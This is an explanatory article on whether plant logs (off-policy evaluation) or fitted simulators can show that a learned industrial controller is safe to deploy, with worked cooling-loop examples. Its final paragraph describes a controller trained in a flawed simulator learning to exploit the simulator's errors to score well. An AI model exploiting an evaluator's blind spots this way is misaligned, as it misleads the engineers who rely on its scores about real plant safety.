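# Can historical logs or simulators show that a learned industrial controller is safe to deploy?

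## Learned controllers, plant records and safety cases

An industrial controller reads measurements from a physical process and adjusts the equipment to keep temperatures, pressures and flows where they should be. Engineers have traditionally written its rules by hand. A learned controller uses a model trained on data to make its decisions. Over the past decade, researchers and companies have built learned controllers for cooling plants, distillation columns, bioreactors and other equipment.

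Testing a learned controller on a running plant is risky, because a wrong action can spoil a batch, wreck a compressor or, in the worst case, injure someone. Developers therefore try to determine beforehand whether it is safe, using records of how the plant ran under its old controller or computer models fitted to those records. How much either can establish is disputed.

### How engineers control a plant

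The lowest level of any plant consists of sensors, which measure things like temperature and flow, and actuators, which are the valves, pumps, fans and heaters. A local controller connects them in a fast loop, comparing a measurement with a target value (the setpoint) and adjusting an actuator to reduce the difference (the error). The usual algorithm is proportional–integral–derivative (PID) control, which computes its correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. According to *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026), PID is still the predominant method at this level in chemical plants.

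The supervisory layer chooses the setpoints. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement. Every few hours or days, an optimiser uses prices and a steady-state model of the plant to work out the most profitable operating point. Below it, a supervisory controller steers the plant towards that point, usually by model predictive control, which uses a model to plan several moves ahead, applies the first, then measures and plans again. The local loops carry out the result within seconds. Many plants use a cruder method for the supervisory layer. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, worked on large buildings where hand-written rules decided when to run each chiller (a machine that cools water) and set its target water temperature.

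Independent protection is equipment or logic, separate from the controller, that brings the plant to a safe state when a limit is crossed. On a cooling loop, it might be a high-temperature switch with its own sensor, wired to cut power to whatever is producing the heat. Engineers use the term "demand" for an event that requires the protection to act.

The same plant also keeps its own log in a historian, a database that stores sensor readings and control actions over time. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies, places the historian at the site-wide level, above field devices, local controllers and supervisory systems.

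### Where the learned controller goes

A learned controller usually takes over choosing setpoints and leaves the fast loops alone. Luo and colleagues' controller took in about 50 measurements every five minutes and sent back a list of setpoints and on/off decisions. The building's management system then ran its own safety checks on the list and could change it before anything reached the equipment. In a more recent design, described in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a large language model writes two purity targets every five minutes for a simulated distillation column, while an unchanged lower layer moves the valves. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) also describes learning in the fast loops, though often to tune a PID controller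 rather than replace it.

Having the program give setpoints to lower-level control loops limits what it can command, which helps. A bad decision can still do harm, because the loops will track a dangerous setpoint as accurately as a good one. Rosenthal points out that a pair of setpoints can look reasonable and still put the plant in an unsafe condition a few cycles later. CISA advises caution with any AI system that directly influences control, because trouble can escalate before operators notice it.

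Most learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty for each, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Failed attempts do no harm in a video game, but Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* that they are an unacceptable risk on a power grid. The same review finds that training on real equipment is rare and mostly confined to low-risk settings such as building energy management. Such training is also slow, because a plant sampled every five minutes yields only around 300 data points a day. Himmel and colleagues add that experiments on a chemical plant often mean stopping production.

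Trial and error on a live system is sometimes acceptable. Luo and colleagues let their controller explore a little on the live buildings and retrained it each day. Every action had fixed bounds, and the facility managers could tolerate small excursions in the measurements. These conditions would not help much in a plant where an excursion could be a runaway reaction.

### A cooling loop for the worked examples

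In a simple example, a cooling loop circulates chilled water through process equipment that must stay below a temperature limit. Once an hour, the supervisory controller chooses a lowered, usual or raised setpoint for the water temperature. Raising the setpoint saves energy but brings the equipment closer to its temperature limit. A six-hour shift has six decisions, so there are 3⁶ = 729 possible sequences of setpoints.

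The existing controller is whatever ran the plant while the log was being recorded, and the candidate controller is the learned one being considered for deployment. The technical literature calls them the behaviour policy and the target policy. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to each situation. In this example, the existing controller picks the usual setpoint with probability 0.9 and each alternative with probability 0.05. A year has 1,460 six-hour shifts and 8,760 hourly decisions, of which about 438 will be "raised" and another 438 "lowered". The setpoint stays at "usual" throughout about 53% of shifts (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

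Two more terms complete the picture. The state is the condition of the plant at a given moment, as far as it matters for what happens next: temperatures, flows, heat load, which pumps are running. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions over a shift. Write s₀ for the starting state, a₀ for the first action, s₁ for the state an hour later, and so on. The probability of a particular trajectory is then a product, which Bloor and colleagues write for the general case:

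P(trajectory) = p(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × p(s₁|s₀,a₀) × … × π(a₅|s₅) × p(s₆|s₅,a₅)

Each π factor is the probability that the controller picks a given action in a given state, and each p factor is the probability that the plant moves from one state to the next. Replacing the controller changes only the π factors. Nearly every attempt to judge a new controller from old data relies on this.

Inference from a plant's log holds only if the recorded state includes everything that affects both the controller's choice and what the plant does next, and if the plant keeps behaving as it did while the log was recorded. Neither is safe to assume. Luo and colleagues call their sensor readings a "state" by convention, but say in a footnote that the readings may not be enough to predict what comes next. They also report that mineral scale and dirt reduced their chillers' performance over months, that cleaning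 abruptly restored it, and that temperature sensors drifted until someone recalibrated them.

### Average performance is not safety

A controller's performance is normally an average. Over many shifts, how much energy did it use, or how much product did it make? Safety asks for something else, the probability of a violation, meaning a breach of a stated operating limit. For the cooling loop a violation is a temperature above the limit at any time in the shift. To find its probability under a given controller, add up the probabilities of all the trajectories in which the temperature crosses the limit. (The state at the end of each hour therefore has to include the highest temperature reached during it, or a peak between readings would vanish.)

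Average performance can improve while safety gets worse. Suppose the existing controller uses 100 units of energy per shift and has one violation in 1,000 shifts, and a candidate uses 90 units and has five. The candidate uses 10% less energy but has five times as many violations, which the energy figures alone would not show.

The safety measure itself can also be an average. In a standard formulation of reinforcement learning, the program optimises its expected performance while keeping the *expected* total of some penalty under a threshold. As Bloor and colleagues stress, this allows individual violations as long as the average over many runs is low enough. An average over time can also hide violations. If the limit is 30°C, a shift with five hours at 26°C and one at 34°C violates it, even though the average is about 27°C. Su and colleagues distinguish limits on a sum or average, limits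 on a probability, and limits that must hold at every instant, and they place most power-system limits in the last group. According to Bloor and colleagues, process plants usually need limits that hold at every instant too. But for a real plant with random disturbances and an imperfect model, nobody can prove in advance that the temperature will never cross the limit, so the argument ends up being about how small the probability is.

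Operating limits are hard to write down in full. The facility managers who worked with Luo and colleagues could tell whether something was wrong in a given situation, but could not easily list every constraint ahead of time. The final specification had 59 constraints on actions and 24 on measurements, some so tight that the old controller also broke them. A violation is therefore not necessarily an accident, and how much a count of violations shows about safety depends on how well the limits were chosen.

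### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Several safety-critical industries use safety cases, which are a type of assurance case. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, cites a standard definition of assurance cases that requires "a convincing and sound argument for a claim on the basis of tangible evidence". The paper also states that claims and evidence are valid only in a specific context.

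For the cooling loop, the claim might be that no more than one shift in 1,000 will contain a violation over the next twelve months if the candidate controller chooses the setpoints. The evidence might be a year of logs, a set of simulator runs and the test records of the high-temperature switch. The argument has to explain why those records are relevant to a controller that did not produce them. It also has to state its assumptions, such as that the heat load stays within last year's range or that the sensors are in calibration. If one of them fails, the claim loses its support, however good the data were. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates claims that assert safety outright from claims that it holds only under constraints. Claims about plant controllers will nearly always need constraints to be accurate.

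A benchmark score provides much less evidence. It measures how a system did on a fixed set of test problems, but doesn't establish what the result implies for a particular plant. Rosenthal's study of a simulated column illustrates this with both favourable and unfavourable results. In the best cases, the language model's tracking error was about a third of a well-tuned conventional controller's when bringing the column to new purity targets away from its normal operating point. Its error was about ten times the conventional controller's when holding the column steady against a disturbance. The headline figure therefore depends on who chose the scenarios, and neither figure is a probability of violation.

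Scores computed on the plant's own log can also mislead. Luo and colleagues trained a model on historical data to predict energy use and constrained measurements from the state and the proposed action. Its prediction error was low, but they found that its predictions often did not depend on the action at all. The old controller had done much the same thing all year, so the state alone was enough to predict the outcome. A controller cannot use such a model to choose between raising and lowering a setpoint, because the model predicts the same result for both.

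### Three positions and where they part

One position is that logs can provide the evidence that a learned controller is safe, because off-policy evaluation can estimate its violation probability before it runs. Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods that use data recorded under one controller to estimate how another would perform. A second position is that the evidence should come from fitted simulators, often called digital twins, which are computer models of the plant with structure or parameters estimated from its logs. Engineers can run the candidate controller on them through as many shifts as they like, including shifts that never happened. The third position is that neither logs nor simulators provide strong enough evidence, and that safety must rest on independent protection that works whatever the controller does.

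Log-based methods don't require the plant's p factors in the product above, because they reuse recorded outcomes and correct for the change in π. A simulator has to supply the p factors, whether from physical laws, data, or a mixture of the two. Himmel and colleagues judge that physics-based models extrapolate better but are expensive to build and maintain. Independent protection is meant to make the safety claim depend as little as possible on either log-based methods or simulators.

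Part of the disagreement is about coverage, the extent to which the log contains the situations and actions that the candidate would produce. Suppose the candidate tends to raise the setpoint for the first three hours of a shift. The existing controller does that with probability 0.05³, or once in 8,000 shifts, which is about once in five and a half years. A simulator can calculate a temperature for such a shift from its equations, but there are almost no records to check the result against. Coverage is usually worse than in this example because most industrial controllers, as Bloor and colleagues note, do not vary their choices at random. They always respond to a given state in the same way, so many alternatives have a probability of exactly zero. This is one reason Bloor and colleagues think off-policy evaluation needs more work before process engineers can rely on it.

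Unmeasured confounding is a separate problem, and more data does not fix it. It occurs when an unrecorded factor influences both the action taken and the outcome. The example controller picks its setpoints at random, so the problem cannot arise there. But suppose human operators chose the setpoints instead, and raised them only when they knew that the production line next door was idle and the heat load was about to fall. If nobody recorded the state of that line, raised setpoints would look harmless in the log. A candidate controller that raised them at other times would cause harm that the log did not show, and a simulator fitted to the same log can contain the same error.

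Logs can also miss hazards that are rare or have not happened yet. A controller that causes a violation in one shift out of 1,000 still has almost one chance in four of getting through a year of 1,460 shifts without any (0.999¹⁴⁶⁰ = 0.23), so even a clean year under the controller being assessed would be weak support for the claim sketched above. CISA lists safety-related edge cases among the things that are difficult to capture in industrial data. A blocked filter or a failed pump may not appear in the log, and a simulator will include it only if an engineer thought to add it. With independent protection, nobody has to predict what will make the temperature too high, but the switch must be set to the right limit and work when needed.

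## The case for relying on historical logs

A log records the real plant, with its worn pumps, dirty heat exchangers and imperfect sensors, so a candidate controller can be judged without trusting an engineer's equations for how that equipment behaves. Logs are also cheap, because the plant's data historian stores them anyway. Bloor and colleagues say the cost of gathering new data is a serious obstacle to reinforcement learning in batch processes such as crystallisation.

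Thomas's dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), develops this argument in detail. The first problem it addresses is how to calculate a lower bound on a new controller's performance from data recorded under old controllers. The second is how to search for better controllers while rarely proposing a bad one.

Performance is again an average score, but the score can measure safety. If a shift scores 1 when it has no violations and 0 otherwise, the average score is the probability of a shift without violations. A lower bound of 99% on that probability is therefore an upper bound of 1% on the probability of a shift with a violation.

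### Reweighting the recorded shifts

The basic method is importance sampling. Write τ for a trajectory, P_new(τ) for its probability under the candidate, and P_old(τ) for its probability under the existing controller. Let V(τ) be 1 if the trajectory contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't. The candidate's violation probability is a sum over all possible trajectories:

Σ P_new(τ) × V(τ)

The recorded trajectories came from P_old, so their plain average would give the existing controller's violation probability. But multiplying and dividing each term by P_old(τ) leaves the sum unchanged:

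Σ P_old(τ) × [P_new(τ) / P_old(τ)] × V(τ)

This is an average over the existing controller's shifts, with each shift multiplied by the ratio in brackets, the importance weight w. If the candidate would produce a trajectory twice as often as the existing controller did, that trajectory counts double.

Calculating w might seem to require a model of the plant. However, both probabilities contain the same p factors for the plant's behaviour, and these cancel. Only the controllers' own choices remain:

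w = [π_new(a₀|s₀) / π_old(a₀|s₀)] × … × [π_new(a₅|s₅) / π_old(a₅|s₅)]

For n recorded shifts, the estimate is (w₁V₁ + … + wₙVₙ) / n. It is unbiased if the probabilities used for the existing controller's choices are correct and that controller had some chance of taking every action the candidate would take. Unbiased means that the estimates from many such logs would average out to the true value.

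Thomas proves that the cancellation holds even when a system's true state is partly hidden, as long as both controllers act only on the recorded readings. Dirt in a heat exchanger can therefore affect every temperature in the log without biasing the estimate, provided nobody changed the setpoint because of dirt they noticed but did not record.

The weights also provide a rough check on the calculation, because their expected value is 1. If the average weight in a log is far from 1, either the assumed probabilities are wrong or the log is too small.

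The main drawback is variance. Thomas tested importance sampling on a small navigation problem with up to 100 moves per run, using 500,000 runs of a controller that moved at random to estimate the score of a better one. The estimate was 0.900, which matched the true score to three decimal places. But about 70% of the runs contributed almost nothing, and one contributed 68, even though no run can score more than 1. With only a few runs, such an estimate is occasionally much too high but usually too low, which makes it dangerous to rely on for the probability of a violation.

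### Reducing the variance

An outcome cannot depend on decisions made after it, so per-decision importance sampling weights each hour's outcome using only the ratios up to that hour. The estimate stays unbiased and requires the same information about the existing controller. In Thomas's navigation test, individual runs now contributed between about 0.8 and 1.6.

The method applies to quantities that add up over time, such as energy use. It also works for violations if we count only the first one in each shift, because the probability that a shift has a violation is the sum of the probabilities that the first one happens in each of the six hours. Take a candidate that raises the cooling loop's setpoint in the fourth hour of every shift and leaves it at "usual" otherwise. A first violation in the second hour gets a weight of 1/0.9² ≈ 1.2, because the setpoint hasn't been raised yet, while one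 in the sixth hour, after the change, gets a weight of about 34.

Self-normalised (or weighted) importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of shifts:

estimate = (w₁V₁ + … + wₙVₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

The result always lies between 0 and 1, so a single huge weight can no longer push it far outside that range. Thomas found that its typical squared error was often several orders of magnitude smaller. The method introduces bias, but this disappears as the log grows.

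Self-normalised estimates are biased towards the existing controller's score, which matters for safety because the bias can hide a candidate's dangers as well as its improvements. With only one recorded run, the weight cancels out and the estimate is that run's score, which reflects the existing controller and not the candidate. The bias can persist even with many runs. In one of Thomas's tests, the candidate produced a certain run about half the time, while the existing controller's probability of producing it was around 10⁻⁴⁷. After four million recorded runs, the estimates had barely moved from the existing controller's score of 0.90 towards the candidate's better score of 0.97.

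### Adding a regression

Fitted Q evaluation uses regression instead of the weights. For the cooling loop, Q(s, a) would be the probability of a violation before the end of the shift if the controller takes action a in state s and the candidate makes every later decision.

An analyst works backwards from the last hour, first fitting a regression that predicts from the state and action whether a violation occurs in that hour. The analyst then labels each fifth-hour record 1 if a violation occurred in that hour. Otherwise, the label is the last-hour regression's prediction for the next state and the action the candidate would take there. The analyst fits a new regression to these labels and repeats the process back to the first hour. The final estimate is the first-hour regression's prediction for the candidate's first action, averaged over all the recorded starting states.

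Fitted Q evaluation doesn't require knowing the probability with which the existing controller chose each action. This is a large advantage where human operators set the controls, because nobody knows those probabilities. The bias comes from the regression. If it fits badly, or must extrapolate to actions that rarely appear in the log, nothing corrects the error, and errors for later hours carry over into the labels for earlier ones. Luo and colleagues' model, whose predictions often did not depend on the action, would have given much the same estimate for any candidate controller. Fitted Q evaluation also weakens the claim that logs can be used without trusting a model, because the regression is itself a model, though it predicts outcomes rather than the plant's physics.

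Doubly robust estimation starts from the regression's prediction and uses importance weights to correct it. With a single decision, each record contributes

Q(s, candidate's action) + w × [V − Q(s, recorded action)]

and the estimate is the average of these. The bracket is the regression's error on a case with a known outcome. If the choice probabilities are right, the correction removes the regression's error on average, however bad the regression is (provided the analyst fitted it on separate data). If the regression is exactly right, the bracket averages zero and wrong probabilities do no harm. With several decisions, the method adds a correction of this kind at each step.

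Suppose we treat the whole shift as one decision, and a regression predicts a 2% violation probability for the candidate. The log has 1,000 shifts, of which 30 match what the candidate would have done, each with a weight of 34. If none of the 30 contains a violation, the correction is 30 × 34 × (0 − 0.02) / 1,000 ≈ −0.02, which cancels the regression's prediction and brings the estimate to about zero. But 30 shifts without a violation may be luck, and doubly robust estimation doesn't remove that uncertainty.

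The correction is most useful when the recorded state is incomplete. Voloshin, Le and colleagues found in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that combined estimators of this kind did substantially better than regression alone in a simulated test where the records lacked relevant information.

### How much 1,000 shifts can establish

High-confidence off-policy evaluation allows for the possibility that a candidate controller looks good in the logs by luck. The analyst chooses an error rate, usually 5%, and calculates a lower bound on the candidate's performance that would be wrong for at most 5% of the logs that the plant might have produced. The corresponding 95% confidence level refers to how often the procedure gives a correct bound. Thomas warns that people often misread such bounds. A lower bound of 0.8 doesn't mean that the candidate has a 95%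 chance of performing at least that well, because its true performance is a fixed number.

The simplest margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent contributions that each lie between 0 and b, with error rate δ, it is

margin = b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For the candidate that raises the setpoint once per shift, a recorded shift matches if the existing controller happened to make the same six choices, which has probability 0.05 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.03. A matching shift has a weight of about 34, and every other shift has zero weight. In 1,000 shifts, or about eight months of records, around 30 will match.

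Suppose none of those 30 contains a violation. The importance sampling estimate is then zero, but with b = 34, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 the margin is about 1.3. The upper bound on the violation probability is therefore about 1.3, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. Thomas also considers an empirical Bernstein bound, which accounts for how much the contributions varied. In this log they did not vary at all, and the bound is about 29%.

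An exact binomial calculation gives a better bound. If the candidate's true violation probability were p, the probability of 30 clean shifts in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.095. The violation probability is therefore below about 9.5% with 95% confidence.

The calculations differ so much because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the average contribution, the number of shifts and the range from 0 to 34. It has to hold for any distribution of contributions in that range. The binomial calculation also uses the fact that each matching shift is a yes-or-no trial of the candidate itself.

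That depends on how the existing controller behaved. In the example, it chose at random with the same probabilities in every state, so the matching shifts are a fair sample of the conditions the candidate would face. If it had raised the setpoint more often on cold nights, the matching shifts would be mostly cold nights, and counting them equally would make the candidate look too safe. Importance weights can correct for this, but the binomial bound would then be invalid. The bound would also be invalid for a candidate that chose at random with varying probabilities, because its matching shifts would have unequal weights.

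The binomial bound also assumes that shifts are independent, which is not quite true, because neighbouring shifts share weather and equipment condition, and if one ends hot, the next starts hot. Thirty matching shifts in one mild fortnight would be much weaker evidence than thirty spread over the year. Even if every condition holds, a bound of one violation in 1,000 shifts would require about 3,000 matching shifts without a violation, or roughly 70 years of records.

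Exact bounds are often so wide that practitioners use approximate ones. A common choice is the bootstrap, which resamples the recorded runs to create thousands of artificial logs and measures how much the estimate varies among them. Thomas notes that medical researchers often use one version, and suggests that it may be reliable enough even for high-risk applications. This is doubtful when violations are rare. If the matching shifts contain no violation, neither does any resampled log, so the estimate is always zero and there is no variation to calculate a margin from. A bound that assumes a normal distribution has the same problem, so both methods are least informative for clean records, which are the ones people will want to use to support a safety case.

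The same methods work much better for estimating average performance, because the log contains many examples of the outcome being measured. On a digital-marketing problem with 100,000 recorded runs, one of Thomas's exact methods gave a lower bound of 0.00447 on the new policy's click-through rate, which was actually about 0.00496. The bound was higher than the old policy's rate of 0.00432, which was enough to justify the change.

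### Choosing a candidate on the same log

The bounds above assume that developers chose the controller before looking at the data. In practice, they train many versions and keep the one that looks best, often on the same log they use to evaluate it, so its good results may be due to luck.

Suppose six candidates each raise the setpoint once per shift, each in a different hour, and each has a true violation probability of 10% and about 30 matching shifts. Any one candidate has about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of a clean record, but the chance that at least one of the six has a clean record is about 23%. A developer who picks a candidate with a clean record and reports the 9.5% bound will therefore be wrong almost a quarter of the time, rather than the expected one time in twenty.

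One remedy is to apply a stricter error rate to each candidate. For six candidates, this raises the bound for a clean record from 9.5% to about 15%. But the correction grows with the number of candidates, and training a controller can involve comparing thousands of versions.

Thomas instead divides the log. The developers use a fifth of the recorded runs to choose a single candidate, then test it once on the rest. Overfitting to the first part doesn't bias the test, because the test involves only one candidate and data that had no influence on its selection. For the cooling loop, 800 test shifts would include about 24 matching ones, and a clean record would give a bound of about 12%. That is only slightly worse than the bound from the full log, so holding data back is well worthwhile.

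The dissertation builds this test into a training method called safe policy improvement. The method returns a new controller only if the test gives a high enough lower bound, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found". The probability of returning a bad controller is at most a limit the user chooses, such as 5%.

As Thomas points out, this guarantee does not mean that a controller which passes is safe with 95% confidence. If a company tested 100 dangerous candidates and no safe ones, each on its own fresh data, about five could pass, and all five would be dangerous. The probability that an approved controller is safe also depends on how good the candidates were to begin with, which the test can't determine.

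Test results also become biased if a candidate controller fails and the developers adjust it and retest it on the same data, because those data have then influenced the design. Thomas proposes one version of the method that uses fresh test data for each new controller and another that reuses old test data, arguing that the bias from reuse is small compared with how conservative the bounds already are. That may be true for a few rounds with Hoeffding-style margins, but it would be much harder to defend with a binomial bound, which is only slightly conservative.

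Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, avoid the problem by collecting 300 new runs for every round of training and testing. On the cooling loop, 300 shifts would take 75 days. Even with new data, the risks add up over successive rounds. A 5% error rate per round puts no useful limit on the overall probability of approving a bad controller after 20 rounds. A controller retrained every day, as Luo and colleagues' was, would reach that point in less than three weeks.

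Developers can also get a tighter bound from the same log by keeping the candidate close to the existing controller. Thomas does this by mixing the two, so that in each state the new controller follows the candidate with probability λ and the existing controller with probability 1 − λ. With λ = 0.1, the largest possible weight in the cooling example falls from 34 to about 3, and a log of 1,000 shifts with no violations gives a Hoeffding bound of about 12% instead of 130%. However, the bound now applies to a controller that raises the setpoint in the fourth hour of only about one shift in seven, so it provides little information about the controller the developers wanted.

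Later methods build similar caution into training. Radi and colleagues describe some that keep the learned controller's choices close to those in the data, and others that estimate how uncertain their predictions are and allow for it. A controller trained this way is easier to evaluate, but it still needs to be evaluated.

### Comparisons with true values

On a simulated system, researchers can run the new controller as often as they like and compare each estimate with the true value. In 2021, Voloshin and colleagues tested 33 estimators this way on eight simulated problems, ranging from small networks of states to a video game. For each experiment, they chose an old and a new controller, generated a log with the old one, and used the new one's average over 10,000 runs as the true value. They measured each estimator's squared error relative to the true value, and how often it came within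 10% of the best estimator.

No method was consistently best. The most successful one, which blends doubly robust estimation with fitted Q evaluation, was near the top in 30% of conditions. Fitted Q evaluation alone was near the top in 24% and was the best regression method when data were scarce. Among methods that use only weights, a per-decision, self-normalised version tended to do best. Methods that combine weights with regression could do worse than regression alone when the researchers had to estimate the old controller's action probabilities from the log, as they would for most human operators.

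The difference between the old controller and the candidate mattered at least as much as the length of the runs. Voloshin and colleagues found that, starting from short runs and similar controllers, lengthening the runs made the error about ten times larger, while a comparable increase in the difference between controllers made it about a hundred times larger. Logs are therefore better suited to evaluating small changes to an existing controller than a completely new one. In the video game, where runs lasted 1,000 steps and rewards were infrequent, none of the regression methods convincingly beat averaging the old controller's scores, which ignores the candidate.

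These results give only limited support for using the estimators in a safety case. The errors are for estimates of average scores, not of the probability of a rare violation. All of the controllers chose partly at random, so every action was possible under the old controller. The study also notes that there is no practical way to tune the estimators' settings on a real log, because the log lacks the true value needed to detect a bad setting.

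The benchmark did not measure how well the estimators rank candidates, which is different from how accurate they are. An estimator that halves every candidate's violation probability would rank them perfectly but still make dangerous ones look safe. Good ranking helps developers decide which candidate to test next, but they need an accurate violation probability to decide whether to deploy one.

Radi and colleagues studied the deployment decision itself, using a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill. In each round, they trained a controller on 20 recorded runs and used the other 280 to calculate an approximate 95% lower bound on its performance. Two of their three training methods produced controllers that were actually better than the old one. They never detected the improvement with bounds from self-normalised importance sampling, but they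 did with bounds from a doubly robust estimator and from a learned model of the car.

The learned model succeeded on a car whose state consists of just two numbers, position and speed, so its success doesn't settle whether the same approach would work on a plant. Voloshin and colleagues found that estimators that learn how a system moves from state to state were often among the worst on complicated problems, because small errors compound over a long run.

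## The case for relying on simulators

The learned models in those tests had only recorded runs from which to learn how each system moves from one state to the next. A plant simulator can also include what engineers already know, such as the fact that heat cannot vanish, how a pump's flow depends on its speed and roughly how much heat an exchanger can transfer. These relationships hold whichever controller chooses the setpoints.

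Simulators also allow tests that no operator would permit on the plant. Engineers can stop a pump in the hottest hour of the year, block a filter or make a temperature sensor stick, using only computing time. They can give the existing and candidate controllers the same weather, heat load and faults, so that any difference in the result comes from the controllers. If the developers change the candidate after a failure, they can generate fresh test shifts overnight instead of waiting months for the real loop to produce them.

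A simulator can also support a safety case without reproducing every detail of the real system. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) compares several standards of accuracy. The strictest, which it associates with the ideal of a digital twin, requires the right distribution of whole trajectories under every controller of interest. A weaker one requires only the right average score for each controller. In the paper's example, the environment includes a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static fails the strict standard but can meet the weaker one perfectly. If the score counts shifts without violations, a safety case needs only the weaker standard. The simulator has to give the right violation probability for the candidate controller, and can ignore anything that doesn't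 affect that probability.

### Physical laws, records and mixtures of the two

A first-principles simulator consists of equations from physics and chemistry. For the cooling loop, the simplest version is an energy balance that updates the equipment's temperature T every minute or so:

T_next = T + (Δt / C) × [Q − K × (T − T_water)]

Q is the rate at which the equipment produces heat, T_water is the temperature of the chilled water, K measures how readily heat passes into the water, C is the heat needed to warm the equipment by one degree, and Δt is the length of the time step. Physics gives the form of the equation, so only C and K have to be estimated from the log. The usual method is least squares, which chooses the values that minimise the sum of the squared differences between measured and predicted temperatures. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes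 its use for data centres. With only two unknowns, a few days of varied records may be enough. The equation still applies at water temperatures the plant has never used, but the fitted K may not, because K depends on the flow and falls as dirt builds up.

Detailed first-principles simulators can be slow. Zhang and colleagues say that simulating the airflow in a data hall often takes too long for real-time control, and *Physics-Informed Neural Network Digital Twin for Dynamic Tray-Wise Modeling of Distillation Columns* (2026) reports the same problem with digital twins of chemical processes. Speed matters less for testing a controller before deployment than for running a simulator alongside it, but the time needed to simulate each shift still adds up in a test of several thousand shifts.

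A data-driven simulator replaces the equations with a model fitted entirely to records. In *Reliable Offline Model-based Optimization for Industrial Process Control*, Feng and Guan (2022) built one at Siemens for a production line that makes worm gears for car steering. Each of their 19,760 records held three readings of the surroundings, four machine settings and seven measurements of the finished gear. They fitted five generative adversarial networks, each of which pairs a neural network that generates measurements with another trained to tell them from real ones. Such networks can reproduce measurements that vary together or have lopsided distributions, which simpler models often get wrong. But a data-driven simulator is not constrained to obey physical laws in unfamiliar conditions. Disagreement among the five networks rose as Feng and Guan replaced up to three of the seven inputs with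 random values, but began to fall as they replaced more, so it was not a reliable warning that conditions were unfamiliar.

Hybrid simulators combine the two approaches. One way is to train a neural network to minimise

error on the records + λ × departure from the physical equations

where λ sets how much the physics counts. The distillation paper cites a survey that found no systematic method for choosing this balance. Another way is to use physical equations for some equipment and fitted models for the rest. Datongnon, LeJeune and colleagues (2026), in *An Exemplar of a Digital Twin in Mechanical Engineering*, documented how engineers made these choices for an industrial fluid loop at CETIM, a French technical centre, because they found little published guidance on building hybrid twins. A safety case needs this kind of documentation. Otherwise, a reviewer can't tell which predictions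 come from a physical law and which come from a curve fitted to last year's data.

Zhang and colleagues built a digital twin of a data centre that closely matched historical data. They modelled the equipment from its layout and the manufacturers' specifications, varied the main settings in simulation, trained a fast approximate model on the results, and used that model to fit the twin to the data. The average errors for the six quantities they list ranged from 0.5% for the temperature of the returning chilled water to 2.9% for pump power. However, they list no error for the temperature of the air entering the servers, which was the one that had to stay within a safe range, between 18°C and 27°C. Their best learned controller used 4.09% less energy than a conventional one and never broke those limits, but they measured both results in the twin, not on the live plant.

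### How errors accumulate

Small errors at each step can add up to a large error in the violation probability. Suppose the simulator and the plant start a shift in the same state, under the same controller. Let e be the total variation distance between their distributions for the next state, which is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any event. If e = 0.001, the probability of any event in the next step differs by at most 0.1 percentage points between the simulator and the plant.

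Two distributions that differ by e have a proportion 1 − e of their probability in common. An analyst can therefore imagine drawing the simulated and real next states together, in such a way that they are identical with probability 1 − e. As long as they are identical, the controller faces the same situation in both, and the next step again separates them with probability at most e. Over H steps, the probability that they separate at any point is at most e added up H times. If they never separate, both shifts contain a violation or neither does. It follows that

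|simulated violation probability − true violation probability| ≤ H × e

With e = 0.001, the error over a six-hour shift of hourly steps is at most 0.006. For a controller that acts every five minutes, a day has 288 steps and the error is at most 0.288. Even an error of 0.006 is too large to support the safety claim in the earlier example, which allowed a violation in one shift out of 1,000. The simulator could give a violation probability of zero when the true probability was 0.006, six times what the claim allows.

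The bound is a version of the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that adding the errors from each step overstates the total, because the sum counts probability that has already separated as if it could separate again. If the one-step error is at most e in every state, at least (1 − e)^H of the overlap between the simulated and real distributions remains after H steps, so the total error is at most 1 − (1 − e)^H. This lowers the bound for the day from 0.288 to 0.250.

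Lobel and Parr also construct a pair of systems that reaches their bound, which shows that nobody can improve on it without further assumptions. The equivalent for a plant would be a simulator whose pump never fails, when the real pump has a 0.1% chance of failing in each five-minute step and every failure causes a violation. Each of the simulator's five-minute predictions would be within 0.001 of the truth, but it would put the probability of a violation over a day at zero, when the true probability is 25%.

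The error matters only in situations that the candidate reaches. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the lemma in which e is an average along the controller's own path through the simulator. If the candidate never performs a cold start, it doesn't matter that a simulator of the cooling loop is poor at predicting one. But high accuracy over the historical log doesn't establish that e is small, because the log follows the existing controller's path.

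Training in the simulator makes this worse, because if the simulator wrongly shows that a raised setpoint is harmless, the controller can get high scores by raising it. Dann and colleagues warn that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one crucial step, which the controller then learns to visit repeatedly. The simulator may therefore be less accurate for this controller than for most others. Testing the controller in a second simulator that wasn't used for training helps only if the second has different errors, and two simulators fitted to the same log may share many errors.

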